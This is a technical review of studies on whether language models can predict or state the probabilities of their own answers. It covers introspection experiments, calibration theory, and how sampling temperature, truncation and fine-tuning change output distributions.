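Most probability self-reports are about a hypothetical prompt, as in "If I asked you to name a colour that some people like best, how likely would you be to answer red?" The model computes logits after the word "best", but they are for the next token of the user's sentence, such as the comma. It has never computed the distribution over colours that would follow the request to name a colour on its own, so it has to estimate that distribution afresh and cannot retrieve it from stored activations.

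A correct report would therefore show that the model can predict its own behaviour, but not that it can read its own logits. The prediction could come from the same internal tendencies that would produce "red", from a fact learned in training, or from a general idea of how chatbots answer. Only a comparison with a similar model could show whether privileged access contributed.

Ackerman provides some evidence that the internal tendencies play a role, without asking for any probabilities. In one game, a model can either answer a multiple-choice question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is to maximise the team's score. A separate test had recorded the model's probabilities for each question's four options. If the model has access to a signal related to those probabilities, it should pass questions to its teammate more often when the probabilities were spread out.

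Ackerman found that the decision to delegate correlated with the entropy of the options in most of the models that returned token probabilities, on both science and general-knowledge questions. The analysis controlled for the topic, the length of the question and, among other things, the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. The highest correlation was nearly 0.5, which leaves unexplained about three quarters of the variation that remained after these controls. Outward signs of difficulty often predicted the decisions at least as well as entropy did.

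A second game is closer to a self-report. The prompt repeats a question from the earlier test, states that the model's answer was wrong and requires a different one, but doesn't show the original answer. To succeed reliably, the model has to predict its original answer. Several models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral message that their response had been "lost in transmission". For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, random guessing, picking implausible options and added noise could not explain the increase on either set of questions. When these models switched, they tended to choose the option that had been second most likely in the original test. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

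These results suggest that a model has some information about which answers it favours and how strongly, even in a new context. They don't show that it could turn this information into a percentage. Ackerman also found that when models chose to answer a question in the first game, their answer differed from the one they gave in the original test nearly 30% of the time. A signal that arises in the new context may therefore reflect a somewhat different distribution from the one in the old context.

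### Requirements for each target

Reporting the answer distribution requires the most information. A model would need to combine the probabilities of many possible wordings under the tester's grouping rule and, if it normally reasons first, predict where that reasoning would lead. It could avoid this by running the prompt. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could estimate its uncertainty by generating several answers the user doesn't see and comparing them. With a tool that opens fresh conversations at the user's settings, a model could count how often each answer appears and report the frequencies. That report could be very accurate, but anyone else with the same tool could produce it too.

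| Target | What a model needs in order to report it | Is it available? |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified distribution, for a prompt already in the conversation | Stored activations that carry the probabilities, and a way to express them as numbers | Partly. The activations remain, and Geiping's training made some of the information reportable. |
| Unmodified distribution, for a hypothetical prompt | An estimate of logits that the network has not computed | Only as a prediction. Ackerman's games point to a weak signal. |
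| Sampled distribution, with settings that vary | The unmodified distribution, the temperature, the truncation and their order | Not from the logits. The prompt can state the settings, and a long sampled text contains evidence of the temperature. |
| Sampled distribution, with one fixed setting | A default learned from outputs at that setting | Possible through training, as long as nobody changes the setting. |
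| Answer distribution, without reasoning | The sampled distribution at every token, a sum over wordings and the grouping rule | The prompt can state the rule. The sum requires a learned estimate or repeated runs. |
| Answer distribution, after reasoning | All of this, plus a forecast of the possible lines of reasoning and their results | Before the reasoning starts, only through a learned estimate or repeated runs. |

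## Experiments on whether models can foresee their own answers

The most direct test of a probability self-report would be to ask a model how likely it is to give an answer, run the prompt many times and compare the two numbers. Four studies come close to this, but none of them does exactly that. They differ in what the model produces and in what the researchers compare it with:

| Study | What the model produces | Target | Sampler | Runs per prompt |
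|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues, main test | A one-word prediction | The model's top answer | Temperature 0 | 1 |
| Binder and colleagues, spread test | Repeated one-word predictions | The answer distribution | Temperature 1 | 20 |
| Nakkiran and colleagues, adapter test | An immediate final answer | The answer distribution | Temperature 1 | 50 |
| Kirchhof and colleagues | A summary in words | The answer distribution | Temperature 1, no truncation | 50 |
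| *Me, Myself, and π*, ethical dilemmas | Two probabilities | The average of the probabilities it states after reasoning | Not stated | 10 |

### Predicting a property of the top answer

Binder and colleagues gave models short prompts, such as a list of animals to continue. In a separate conversation, they asked the model to predict the second character of its response to that prompt. If the model continues the list with "horse", the correct prediction is "o". They also asked about the first word of the response, whether a number would be even, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. They asked about properties like these because a model could answer "What would your output be?" by ignoring the question and responding to the original prompt. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

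In the main test, the target was the model's answer at temperature 0, so each prompt had a single correct prediction. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common response to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, using six sets of prompts, and tested it on six other sets with the same properties to predict. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

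Part of that rise may have come from a greater willingness to answer. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about their own behaviour, or answered in the wrong form, and the researchers counted these responses as wrong predictions.

The comparison with a second model avoids this problem, because both models were trained on the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, after training on the same facts about Llama, reached only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, a difference in general predictive ability can't explain the gap. More examples didn't close the gap either, since in a separate test of training size, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had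 an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points when predicting itself.

GPT-4o and Llama are quite different models, though, and may differ in which animal they would put next. A model nearly identical to Llama might have predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama did. Song, Hu and Mahowald used that kind of comparison and found no privileged access in models that had not been trained to predict themselves.

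Another experiment gives better evidence that the predictions depend on the model's current behaviour. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its answers, but the new training included no questions about its own behaviour. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about itself in the first round of training, its predictions should have matched the old answers better.

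The ability didn't extend to long responses. Models failed to beat the guessing baseline when predicting the name of the main character in a story they would write, the length of a response, or whether a film review would be positive. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was correct 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

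### Predictions that vary as the answers do

The training examples contained only the model's answer at temperature 0, with no information about how likely the other answers were. Binder and colleagues nevertheless found that the trained models' predictions varied in much the same way as their answers. They sampled 20 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts at temperature 1, and 20 predictions for each question about those prompts at the same temperature. They don't mention top-p or top-k.

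In their example, a model names "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If its predictions match its behaviour perfectly, it will predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time and "e" 30%.

To measure the match, the researchers grouped behaviours by how often they occurred and compared each group's average frequency with the average frequency of the corresponding predictions. When Llama predicted the second character of its next animal, the average gap was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 after it. Training on another model's behaviour reduced the gap only to 21.3 points. The match also held for the second and third most likely behaviours. GPT-4o had similar results for several properties. Llama had no clear advantage when asked about its ethical stance or which options it would choose.

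Errors can cancel out within a group, so a gap of 8.7 points doesn't mean the typical prediction was off by 8.7 points. Suppose two prompts each lead to "a" half the time, and the model predicts "a" 20% of the time for one and 80% for the other. The average prediction is 50%, so the gap would be zero.

The model also never states a probability in this experiment. A user who asks once gets the reply "a" and can't tell whether its probability is 70% or 99%. To find out, the user would have to repeat the question many times, and could just as easily repeat the original prompt.

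Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may simulate their own answer internally and then work out the requested property. If so, the predictions could have the same spread as the answers without the network ever representing "70%" as a quantity it could report. Predicting an answer this way is a form of self-prediction, but reporting its probability would take a further step.

Unlike a stated percentage, this kind of prediction changes with the sampler. If every animal and letter in the example is a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of an answer with "a" as its second character from 70% to 80%:

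$$\frac{0.6^2 + 0.1^2}{0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.80$$

At the same temperature, the model would predict "a" 84% of the time:

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.84$$

The two still roughly agree, although the network has no information about the temperature. A stated probability of 70% would now be 10 points too low.

### Why a base model might know its answers in advance

Nakkiran and colleagues came to the question of foresight while trying to explain why base models' answers are often calibrated. They measured a model's confidence as the share of the most common answer among 50 replies. If the model is calibrated, answers with a 70% share, for example, are correct 70% of the time.

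This measures whether the answers are right, so it isn't a test of self-reports. But their explanation for it depends on what the model can foresee:

1. Suppose a model's most common answer has a share of 70% on a group of questions, but is right on only 60% of them. The model could then reduce its training penalty by giving that answer less probability. With two possible answers per question, lowering the share to 60% would cut the average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673.
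2. Training a base model should remove such errors if the correction is easy to learn.
3. The correction is easy to learn if the model can tell, before and during its reply, how likely it is to end up giving that answer.
4. A base model should therefore be calibrated on questions where it can easily predict its own answer distribution before it starts writing.

The third step follows from the way language models write. A model can't directly lower the probability of all the texts that mean "Paris". It has to adjust one token at a time. If $g(t)$ is the probability of ending up with a Paris answer after the first token $t$, then multiplying the weight of every Paris text by $k$ changes the first-token probabilities to

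$$P'(t) \propto P(t)\,[k\,g(t) + 1 - g(t)]$$

In the earlier example about the capital of France, halving the weight of all the Paris texts lowers the probability of "Paris" as the first token from 40% to 38%. It raises the probability of "The" from 25% to 27%, because "The" leads to a Paris answer less often. To make the right adjustment, the network needs at least an implicit estimate of $g(t)$ for each opening.

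Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of the kind described in the first step is possible. They support the other links with proofs of weaker statements and with experiments. The claim that training removes every easily learned error is a plausible assumption.

### When calibration holds and when it breaks

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. In more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a few words or a full sentence, and size made little difference.

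Base models that were calibrated when they answered maths problems immediately often became underconfident when they reasoned first. On a set of grade-school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of their answers. The theory predicts this when the answer isn't available before the reasoning.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated too, usually through overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example replies, and one that had also gone through preference optimisation. The first two were better calibrated than the third. This fits the theory, because predicting text and imitating example replies both use the penalty that favours accurate probabilities, while preference optimisation does not.

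Miscalibration after post-training isn't evidence that a model has lost the ability to foresee its answers, since a consistently wrong answer is still easy to predict.

Calibration can also make a self-report look better than it is. In a calibrated base model, the probability of giving the most common answer on average equals the probability that this answer is correct. If the model were asked how likely it was to answer "Paris" and gave its confidence that Paris was correct, the number could still be about right. A tester would have to use questions on which the model's probability of giving an answer differs from its confidence that the answer is correct.

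### What a small adapter can extract

Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether a model can easily predict its own answers by training *adapters*, small sets of additional weights, on Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes. They used grade-school maths problems and three styles of reply: a short answer, a full sentence and step-by-step reasoning. For each problem, they sampled 50 replies from the original model and extracted the final answer from each. They then trained the adapter to give those answers immediately after the problem, skipping any reasoning the original model had written.

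If the original model ended 30 of its 50 replies with "42" and the other 20 with "48", the ideal adapter would answer "42" with probability 0.6 and "48" with probability 0.4, whether or not either answer was correct.

The researchers held out 2,000 problems and measured how far the adapter's distribution $Q$ was from the original model's answer distribution $P$, using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

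$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The divergence is 0 if $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $Q$ gives too little probability to answers that $P$ makes likely. Models whose adapters had a small divergence also tended to be well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

A successful adapter shows that training can turn the problem and the network's internal processing into a good forecast of the answers, but not that the original model can report that forecast. The adapter learned from 50 sampled answers to each of thousands of problems, and the original model never had those samples. Even the adapter only outputs one answer at a time, such as "42", in roughly the right proportions, without stating a probability such as 60%.

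The test also had no second model for comparison. An adapter on a different model might have learned to predict the same answers, especially on problems where most models make similar mistakes. The result is therefore evidence that the answers are predictable, but it doesn't establish whether the model has privileged access to them.

### Describing the spread in words

Kirchhof and colleagues tested whether models can describe their answer distribution in words. Their ideal response to a question about France's main city would be something like "most likely Paris, but possibly Marseille or Toulouse", if the model really gives those answers and gives Paris most often.

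Scoring such a sentence is difficult because it has to be compared with a whole set of texts. Their metric, SelfReflect, turns this into a fill-in-the-word test:

1. The tester samples 50 answers to a question from the model, at temperature 1 with no truncation.
2. The tester samples another answer and hides one of its words.
3. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word after reading the summary.
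4. The judge predicts the same word again, but this time after reading the 50 sampled answers instead of the summary.
5. The score is the distance between the judge's two sets of probabilities, averaged over many words, answers and questions.

In the paper's example, the hidden word is the surname in a sentence about Edmund Barton, Australia's first prime minister. The judge gives "Barton" 70% and "Deakin" 28% when it sees the summary, and 78% and 18% when it sees the sampled answers. A perfect summary would make the two predictions identical, so lower scores are better.

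This method doesn't need an explicit grouping rule, although the judge's reading of the texts partly takes the place of one. The metric scored a good summary higher than one with altered facts in 98.8% of cases, and higher than one that was accurate but left out some possibilities in 93.2%. Its agreement with the majority of human raters was close to the raters' agreement with one another.

The SelfReflect metric is a good test of whether a model mentions the right possibilities, but a less precise test of whether it gets their probabilities right. On multiple-choice questions, where the researchers could compare stated percentages directly with the model's answer frequencies, the metric's ranking of summaries had an average correlation of 0.65 with the correct ranking for each question. Asking a language model to rate the summaries gave a higher correlation, 0.76.

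### Twenty models that did not describe their answers

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,000 questions from each of three trivia and factual-knowledge sets. The baseline was the model's answer at temperature 0, with no mention of alternatives. This baseline is strong because a single answer is the best possible summary when the model always gives that answer. The table shows some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000.

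| Model | Answer at temperature 0 | Prompted summary | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model | 93 | | 96 | 85 |
| Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model | 103 | | 104 | 89 |

Asking for a summary usually made the score worse, and asking the model to reason about the possibilities first made it worse still. The few exceptions were small models that improved on the baseline by one or two points.

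Kirchhof and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen2.5 72B, using another model to judge whether its sampled answers and its summaries contained one possibility or several. The summaries listed several possibilities about two thirds of the time when the sampled answers all agreed, and about 85% of the time when they differed. The researchers describe the content of the summaries as nearly independent of whether the answers vary, which is a little too strong for the pooled figures. But part of the difference comes from mixing easy and hard questions. On the hardest set, the summaries were about equally likely to list several possibilities whether or not the answers varied.

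The wording of the prompts weakens the negative result. The prompts asked the model to summarise "all possible answers to this question" and indicate which were more likely, but not to say what it would itself answer if asked the question 50 times. A model that always answers "Paris" but mentions that some people might say "Marseille" has arguably followed the instructions, yet its SelfReflect score is lower as a result. The result shows that a list of plausible answers is a poor description of a model's own answers, but a more direct question might have produced a better result.

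The researchers also scored two of the four reasoning models, QwQ 32B and a DeepSeek model, against another model's answers, which is the wrong comparison for a test of self-knowledge. They wanted answers produced without reasoning but found no way to turn reasoning off in these two models, so they used answers from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The two models fell furthest below the baseline, by 9 and 12 points, compared with 3 and 1 for the two Qwen3 models. Only the Qwen3 results compare a model's summary with its own answers, and even there the model reasoned before writing the summary but not before answering.

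Fine-tuning is a better test of whether the prompts were the problem, because it shows the model what kind of summary to write. Kirchhof and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B, with reasoning turned off, on 10,000 accurate summaries of its own sampled answers. In some versions, they also used preference optimisation to favour these summaries over single answers. Fine-tuning improved scores on the training questions but not on new questions, even ones from the same dataset. The model seems to have memorised individual summaries without learning a general way to describe its answers.

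The adapters, by contrast, learned to produce answers in roughly the right proportions for some models and styles of reply. This fits the idea that predicting an answer is easier than describing a distribution, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different models and questions. A larger model with more training examples might still learn to do both.

### Summaries of sampled answers

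The method that worked was to sample 10 or 20 answers, put them in the prompt and ask the same model to summarise them. This beat the baseline for nearly every model. Qwen2.5 72B's summaries scored 88, close to the 90 for summaries written by people who had read a set of sampled answers.

So the models could describe a distribution once they had evidence of it, but they had difficulty getting that evidence without sampling. Going from 10 to 20 answers usually gained a point or less, so the method takes fairly little compute when answers are short.

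Like any report based on repeated runs, such a summary can be accurate without privileged access, and its accuracy depends on the sample. Even if the model summarises 20 answers perfectly, an observed share of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

### Probabilities compared with other probabilities

*Me, Myself, and π* is the only one of the four studies in which models state numerical probabilities about their future output. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes 196 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, A and B. The researchers generated 750 dilemmas and kept those on which three judge models gave sufficiently different probabilities.

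For each dilemma, a model responds to three kinds of prompt:

- **Reasoning:** think through the dilemma step by step, then state the probabilities of taking A and B.
- **Gut answer:** state the probabilities directly.
- **Prediction:** without solving the dilemma, predict the probabilities that the model will state after reasoning.

The researchers average the probabilities from 10 reasoning runs to get the target. They then use KL divergence to test whether the predictions, also averaged over 10 runs, are closer to the target than the gut answers are. The gut answers are a sensible baseline because a model can predict its considered opinion without any foresight if its immediate opinion is usually the same.

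The prompts in the appendix show that the model states two probabilities after reasoning, and the "true" value is the average of these statements. The main text describes this target as the model's long-term policy, which suggests a record of what the model chooses, but the model never chooses A or B.

Suppose a model reasons about a dilemma 10 times and ends with "P(A): 0.7" every time. A prediction of 0.7 gets a perfect score. But if the model had to choose, it might choose A all 10 times because A seems better on each run. The 0.7 would then be 30 percentage points too low as a report of how likely the model is to choose A. Such a gap is plausible because GPT-4o and Gemma 4 both described a mix of two options in the earlier experiments and then failed to follow it.

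The test is still a fair measure of whether a model can predict something it will write later, because that is the task in the prompt. It measures agreement between two stated opinions about a dilemma, and that agreement can be high even if neither opinion matches the model's choices.

The appendix gives a sampling temperature of 0 for most outputs but doesn't specify one for the 10 runs. If the temperature was also 0 for those runs, they would be nearly identical, and averaging them would add little.

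### Foresight or caution

The most striking result is that GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned probabilities than its gut answers were. *Me, Myself, and π* takes this as definitive evidence that models have access to their later conclusions before they reason.

A simpler explanation is that the prediction prompt makes the model more cautious. KL divergence heavily penalises extreme probabilities. If the reasoned probability of A is 0.7, a gut answer of 0.95 favours the right action but has a divergence of 0.32, while a prediction of 0.5 has a divergence of only 0.08. A model that responded to every prediction prompt with "50%" could score better than its own gut answers without foreseeing anything. The study doesn't report how well a constant 50% would do, though this baseline would be easy to add.

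The gut-answer prompt is another problem. One version in the appendix asks for the probabilities straight away, while another first tells the model to "Think carefully through the scenario". A comparison with the first version could partly measure the effect of telling the model to consider the dilemma more fully.

The study's analysis of Qwen3 32B is compatible with this explanation. In one of the later layers, the prediction prompt made the model spread its attention more widely over the text. Replacing the gut-answer run's attention pattern with the prediction run's accounted for 23.9% of the change in the model's preference between A and B. The researchers conjecture that wider attention leads the model to analyze the dilemma more broadly. If so, the prediction may be better because the model has considered the dilemma more carefully, which would not require separate access to its future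 answer.

### Other models as predictors

In the benchmark, each model also predicts the others. Across the dilemmas and three other tasks, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). None of the models had been trained to make such predictions, so one of the objections to Binder and colleagues' experiment does not apply here.

The result has limited bearing on probability reports because it combines tasks that test very different abilities. One task is to predict which word the model will write at a given position in its response at temperature 0. Another is to identify which of several similar questions led to a given response, and the last is to guess a secret word from clues. An advantage on any of these could contribute to the overall result.

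It is also unclear how strong the competing predictors were. Their score is the average over all the other models according to the text, but over only the best-scoring ones according to a caption. An average that includes weak predictors is easy to beat. In the table of results, self-prediction scores 68.7% on the dilemmas, just behind Llama 3.3 70B at 70.3%. On the word-prediction task, it scores 54.6%, behind six of the individual models. The paper doesn't explain exactly what the individual models' scores are averaged over, but if they include predictions of other models, a good outside predictor did better than models did, on average, at predicting themselves. The comparison also doesn't control for similarity between models.

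With a small change, the dilemma task could test probability self-reports. The model would have to choose A or B after reasoning, and the tester would count the choices over a couple of hundred runs at a stated temperature. Ten runs would be too few to measure a frequency precisely.

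## Models changed by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Suppose that 60% of the texts containing a certain question continue with answer A and 40% with answer B. A perfectly trained base model gives A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose that developers draw an answer at random from the same texts each time and reward the model if its own answer matches. A model that answers A with probability $p$ has an average reward of

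$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

which is highest when $p = 1$. The best forecast is 60% A, and the best policy is to answer A every time.

A base model's probabilities are forecasts of text, while a policy's probabilities determine how often it takes each action. Two models could therefore have the same information about the texts but different output probabilities. If the base model gives an output a probability of 60% and the policy always produces it, the correct self-reports are 60% and 100%, because each report is about the model's own output.

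### How far a reward moves the probabilities

Developers often stop the model from going all the way to 100% by adding a penalty for leaving the starting model. The standard objective that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyse in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* has such a penalty, with a weight β. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the starting probability of answer $a$, $\pi(a)$ the new one and $r(a)$ the reward, training in its simplest form tries to maximise

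$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The best possible distribution multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \pi_0(b)\, e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

This follows from solving the formula for $r(a)$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

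Suppose that A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.4, that A always has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and that β is 0.25. The factor for A is $e^4$, or 54.6, and the factor for B is 1:

$$\pi^*(A) = \frac{0.6 \times 54.6}{0.6 \times 54.6 + 0.4} = 0.988$$

The share of texts that continue with A is still 60%. If the reward came from people who simply like A better, the model has learned something about their taste and nothing about the question. Even if the reward marks A as correct, 98.8% is not the probability that A is correct, because it depends on a setting that the developers chose:

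| β | Factor for A | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.917 |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 0.988 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.99997 |

With β at 0.25, a model that still reported a 60% chance of answering A would match the frequency of A in the texts, but its report would be 38.8 percentage points below its actual probability of answering A, which would be 98.8%.

With only two answers, lowering the temperature to about 0.09 would have had the same effect. But a reward can change which answer is more probable, and changing the temperature never does. If B had the reward of 1 instead, its probability would rise from 0.4 to 0.973.

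The formula gives the optimum, but a real training run may stop well short of it. Some runs also omit the penalty. Zhao and colleagues do so because a program can check whether their model's answers are correct and short enough, so they see no need to keep the model close to its starting point. As β approaches zero, the optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie, their probabilities keep the same ratios as in the starting model.

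### Whether temperature 1 stays special

Keeling and Street argued for temperature 1 because training normally corrects the probabilities at that value. Reinforcement learning complicates this argument because the model trains on *rollouts*, outputs it has sampled itself, and someone has to choose the sampler settings for them.

Zhao and colleagues tested different sampling temperatures on a small reasoning model. Their method samples several solutions to each maths problem, keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and trains the model to imitate them. Training was stable when solutions were sampled at temperature 1. At 0.3 and 0.6, the solutions became far too short and accuracy fell, sometimes collapsing. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept rising. They explain this by showing that solutions sampled at any other temperature come from a different policy than the one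 the update adjusts, which is the softmax at temperature 1.

The colour prompt shows what such a mismatch can do by itself. Suppose developers sample answers at temperature 0.5, keep all of them, and train the model until its softmax at temperature 1 matches the samples. They then repeat the process with the new model. Each round squares the exponentials of the logits:

| | Red | Blue | Green | Grey |
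|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| After round 1 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| After round 2 | 0.879 | 0.114 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| After round 3 | 0.983 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

No reward was involved, and the model received no information about colours. With rollouts at temperature 1, the samples would already match the model's probabilities, so training on them would not change those probabilities on average. At temperature 1.2, each round would flatten the distribution. Real training also selects solutions, so this example covers only part of what happened in the experiment, but the changes in both go in the same direction.

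Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the flattening effect deliberately in *Internalize the Temperature*. They start with models whose probabilities reinforcement learning has made very concentrated, apply a temperature of 1.2 to each model's own logits, and train the model to produce the resulting distribution at temperature 1. If this worked perfectly on the colour model, red would fall from 50% to 46% in the unmodified distribution. The retrained model at temperature 1 would then give each answer with the same probability as the original model at temperature 1.2. A user couldn't tell the two apart from their answers, but a report of 46% would match only the retrained model's unmodified distribution.

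Temperature 1 is still well defined, but using it doesn't remove the influence of earlier sampler settings, because training can build the effect of a sampling temperature into the weights.

Truncation causes a similar mismatch. Although Zhao and colleagues set the temperature to 1, their rollouts use top-p 0.95, so they come from a slightly different distribution than the full softmax. If developers trained the colour model on samples drawn with top-p 0.9, grey would never be sampled, so its probability would shrink towards zero and red's would rise to 52.6%. Further rounds of this training would change nothing, because top-p 0.9 would then keep all three remaining colours.

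Many reinforcement learning methods also divide each sampled token's probability under the current weights by its probability when the model produced it. Before any update, this ratio should be 1. But if the sampler drew red with probability 0.526 after truncation and the training code computes 0.500 from the full softmax, the ratio is 0.95. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes storing which tokens truncation kept during each rollout and applying the same restriction when updating the model. Both probabilities are then 0.526, and training improves the truncated distribution.

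If the natural setting is the one used in training, it includes the truncation as well as the temperature for a model trained this way. Users may still get output sampled with different settings. Zhao and colleagues train at temperature 1 but test the finished models at 0.6, so their accuracy figures come from a sharper distribution than the one they trained.

### Single draws against descriptions

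The experiment in which GPT-4o described a 70/30 split but always answered A was part of a larger comparison by Jang and colleagues. They gave the model five target distributions and tried ten kinds of prompt, eight that asked for a single draw and two that asked for the whole distribution. For single draws, they called the model 200 times per target at temperature 1. The table shows the total variation distance from the target for four of the ten kinds of prompt.

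| Target | Plain request for one draw | One draw, with a sampling algorithm | List of 20 draws in one reply | Probabilities in one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five numbers, equally likely | 0.743 | 0.700 | 0.000 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.435 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| Two options, 70/30 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Five options, mostly at the two ends | 0.600 | 0.460 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
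| Five options, one at 50% | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.000 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Telling the model about its bias, showing it examples and asking it to reason step by step didn't help much. The best of the eight single-draw prompts still had an average distance of 0.43.

The error of 0.03 is less impressive than it looks, because the model could copy the target from the prompt. If the same descriptions had been scored as reports of GPT-4o's own draws, their average error would have been between 0.49 and 0.55, about half the maximum possible.

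The sampling algorithm failed because GPT-4o picked numbers from too narrow a range. The prompt told it to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, to answer A if the number fell between 0 and 0.7. The numbers it picked for this target ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so it answered A every time, even though it applied the rule correctly.

The lists of 20 draws were not samples either, since the items came in almost the same order across ten separate calls (rank correlation of at least 0.96 for every target). When Jang and colleagues asked for a one-item list, the distance rose to at least 0.30 on all four targets they tested this way. A tester who asks a model to list 20 answers it might give is therefore likely to get a description in the form of a sample.

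The logits show how little a user could do about this. With the 70/30 instruction in the prompt, GPT-4o's logit for A was 14.75 higher than its logit for B, which gives B a probability of about 4 in 10 million at temperature 1. Without the instruction, the gap was only 6.5, or about 1.5 in 1,000. Asking for B 30% of the time thus made B thousands of times less likely. To turn a gap of 14.75 into a 70/30 split, the temperature would have to be

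$$T = \frac{14.75}{\log(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

OpenAI allowed temperatures up to 2, and even at 2, B would have a probability of only 0.06%. The description was therefore wrong about the model at every temperature a user could choose.

Five other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, had the same general problem. Their lists were within 0.05 of the target in all 25 combinations of model and task, but their single draws were more than 0.20 away in 21 of them. The severity varied, with Gemini 3 Flash only 0.055 away from a fair coin and Claude Sonnet 4.5 giving the same side every time. Foster's test of Claude Haiku 5.5 without a random number generator shows that more recent models still have the problem to some extent.

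### Which training widens the gap

Base models were better at single draws. Jang and colleagues compared three of them with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five targets:

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The effect isn't specific to reinforcement learning, because it also appears in Mistral's instruction-tuned model, which its developers describe as trained on example replies without reinforcement learning from human feedback. A plausible reason is that example replies usually contain one good answer to each request, so a model that imitates them learns to settle on one answer. The training penalty still favours accurate forecasts, but the forecasts are now of what a good assistant would write.

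OLMo 2, an open model family whose developers published every stage of training, allows a finer comparison:

| Stage | Average distance from the target | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | |
| Training on example replies | 0.321 | 0.085 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Reinforcement learning added the least error in this sequence, but each stage started from the result of the one before, so the figures don't show how much error reinforcement learning would have added if it had come first.

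Another weakness of the comparisons between base and tuned models is that some of the difference could come from the prompts. The base models were given three worked examples, since they don't reliably follow bare instructions, while the tuned models were given none. To rule this out, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt the same and added different proportions of the weight change from tuning to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the average distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125% of it. The average probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85 and then to 0.95.

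More training isn't harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-Coder, the same base model trained further on ordinary text and code, had an average distance of 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

Base models are still not good samplers. All three failed on both of the uneven five-way targets, by Jang and colleagues' criterion of a distance above 0.20. Tuning did not always make sampling worse, and on the 70/30 target it reduced Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

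### Right about people, wrong about the model

When the prompt states a distribution, asking the model to describe it tests little more than copying. Surveys are a harder test because the model has to estimate how people answered. Jang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion polls. Its descriptions of the public's answers had an average distance of 0.22 from the real results. When it answered each question as 100 different people, with one call per person, the average distance for the pooled answers was 0.46.

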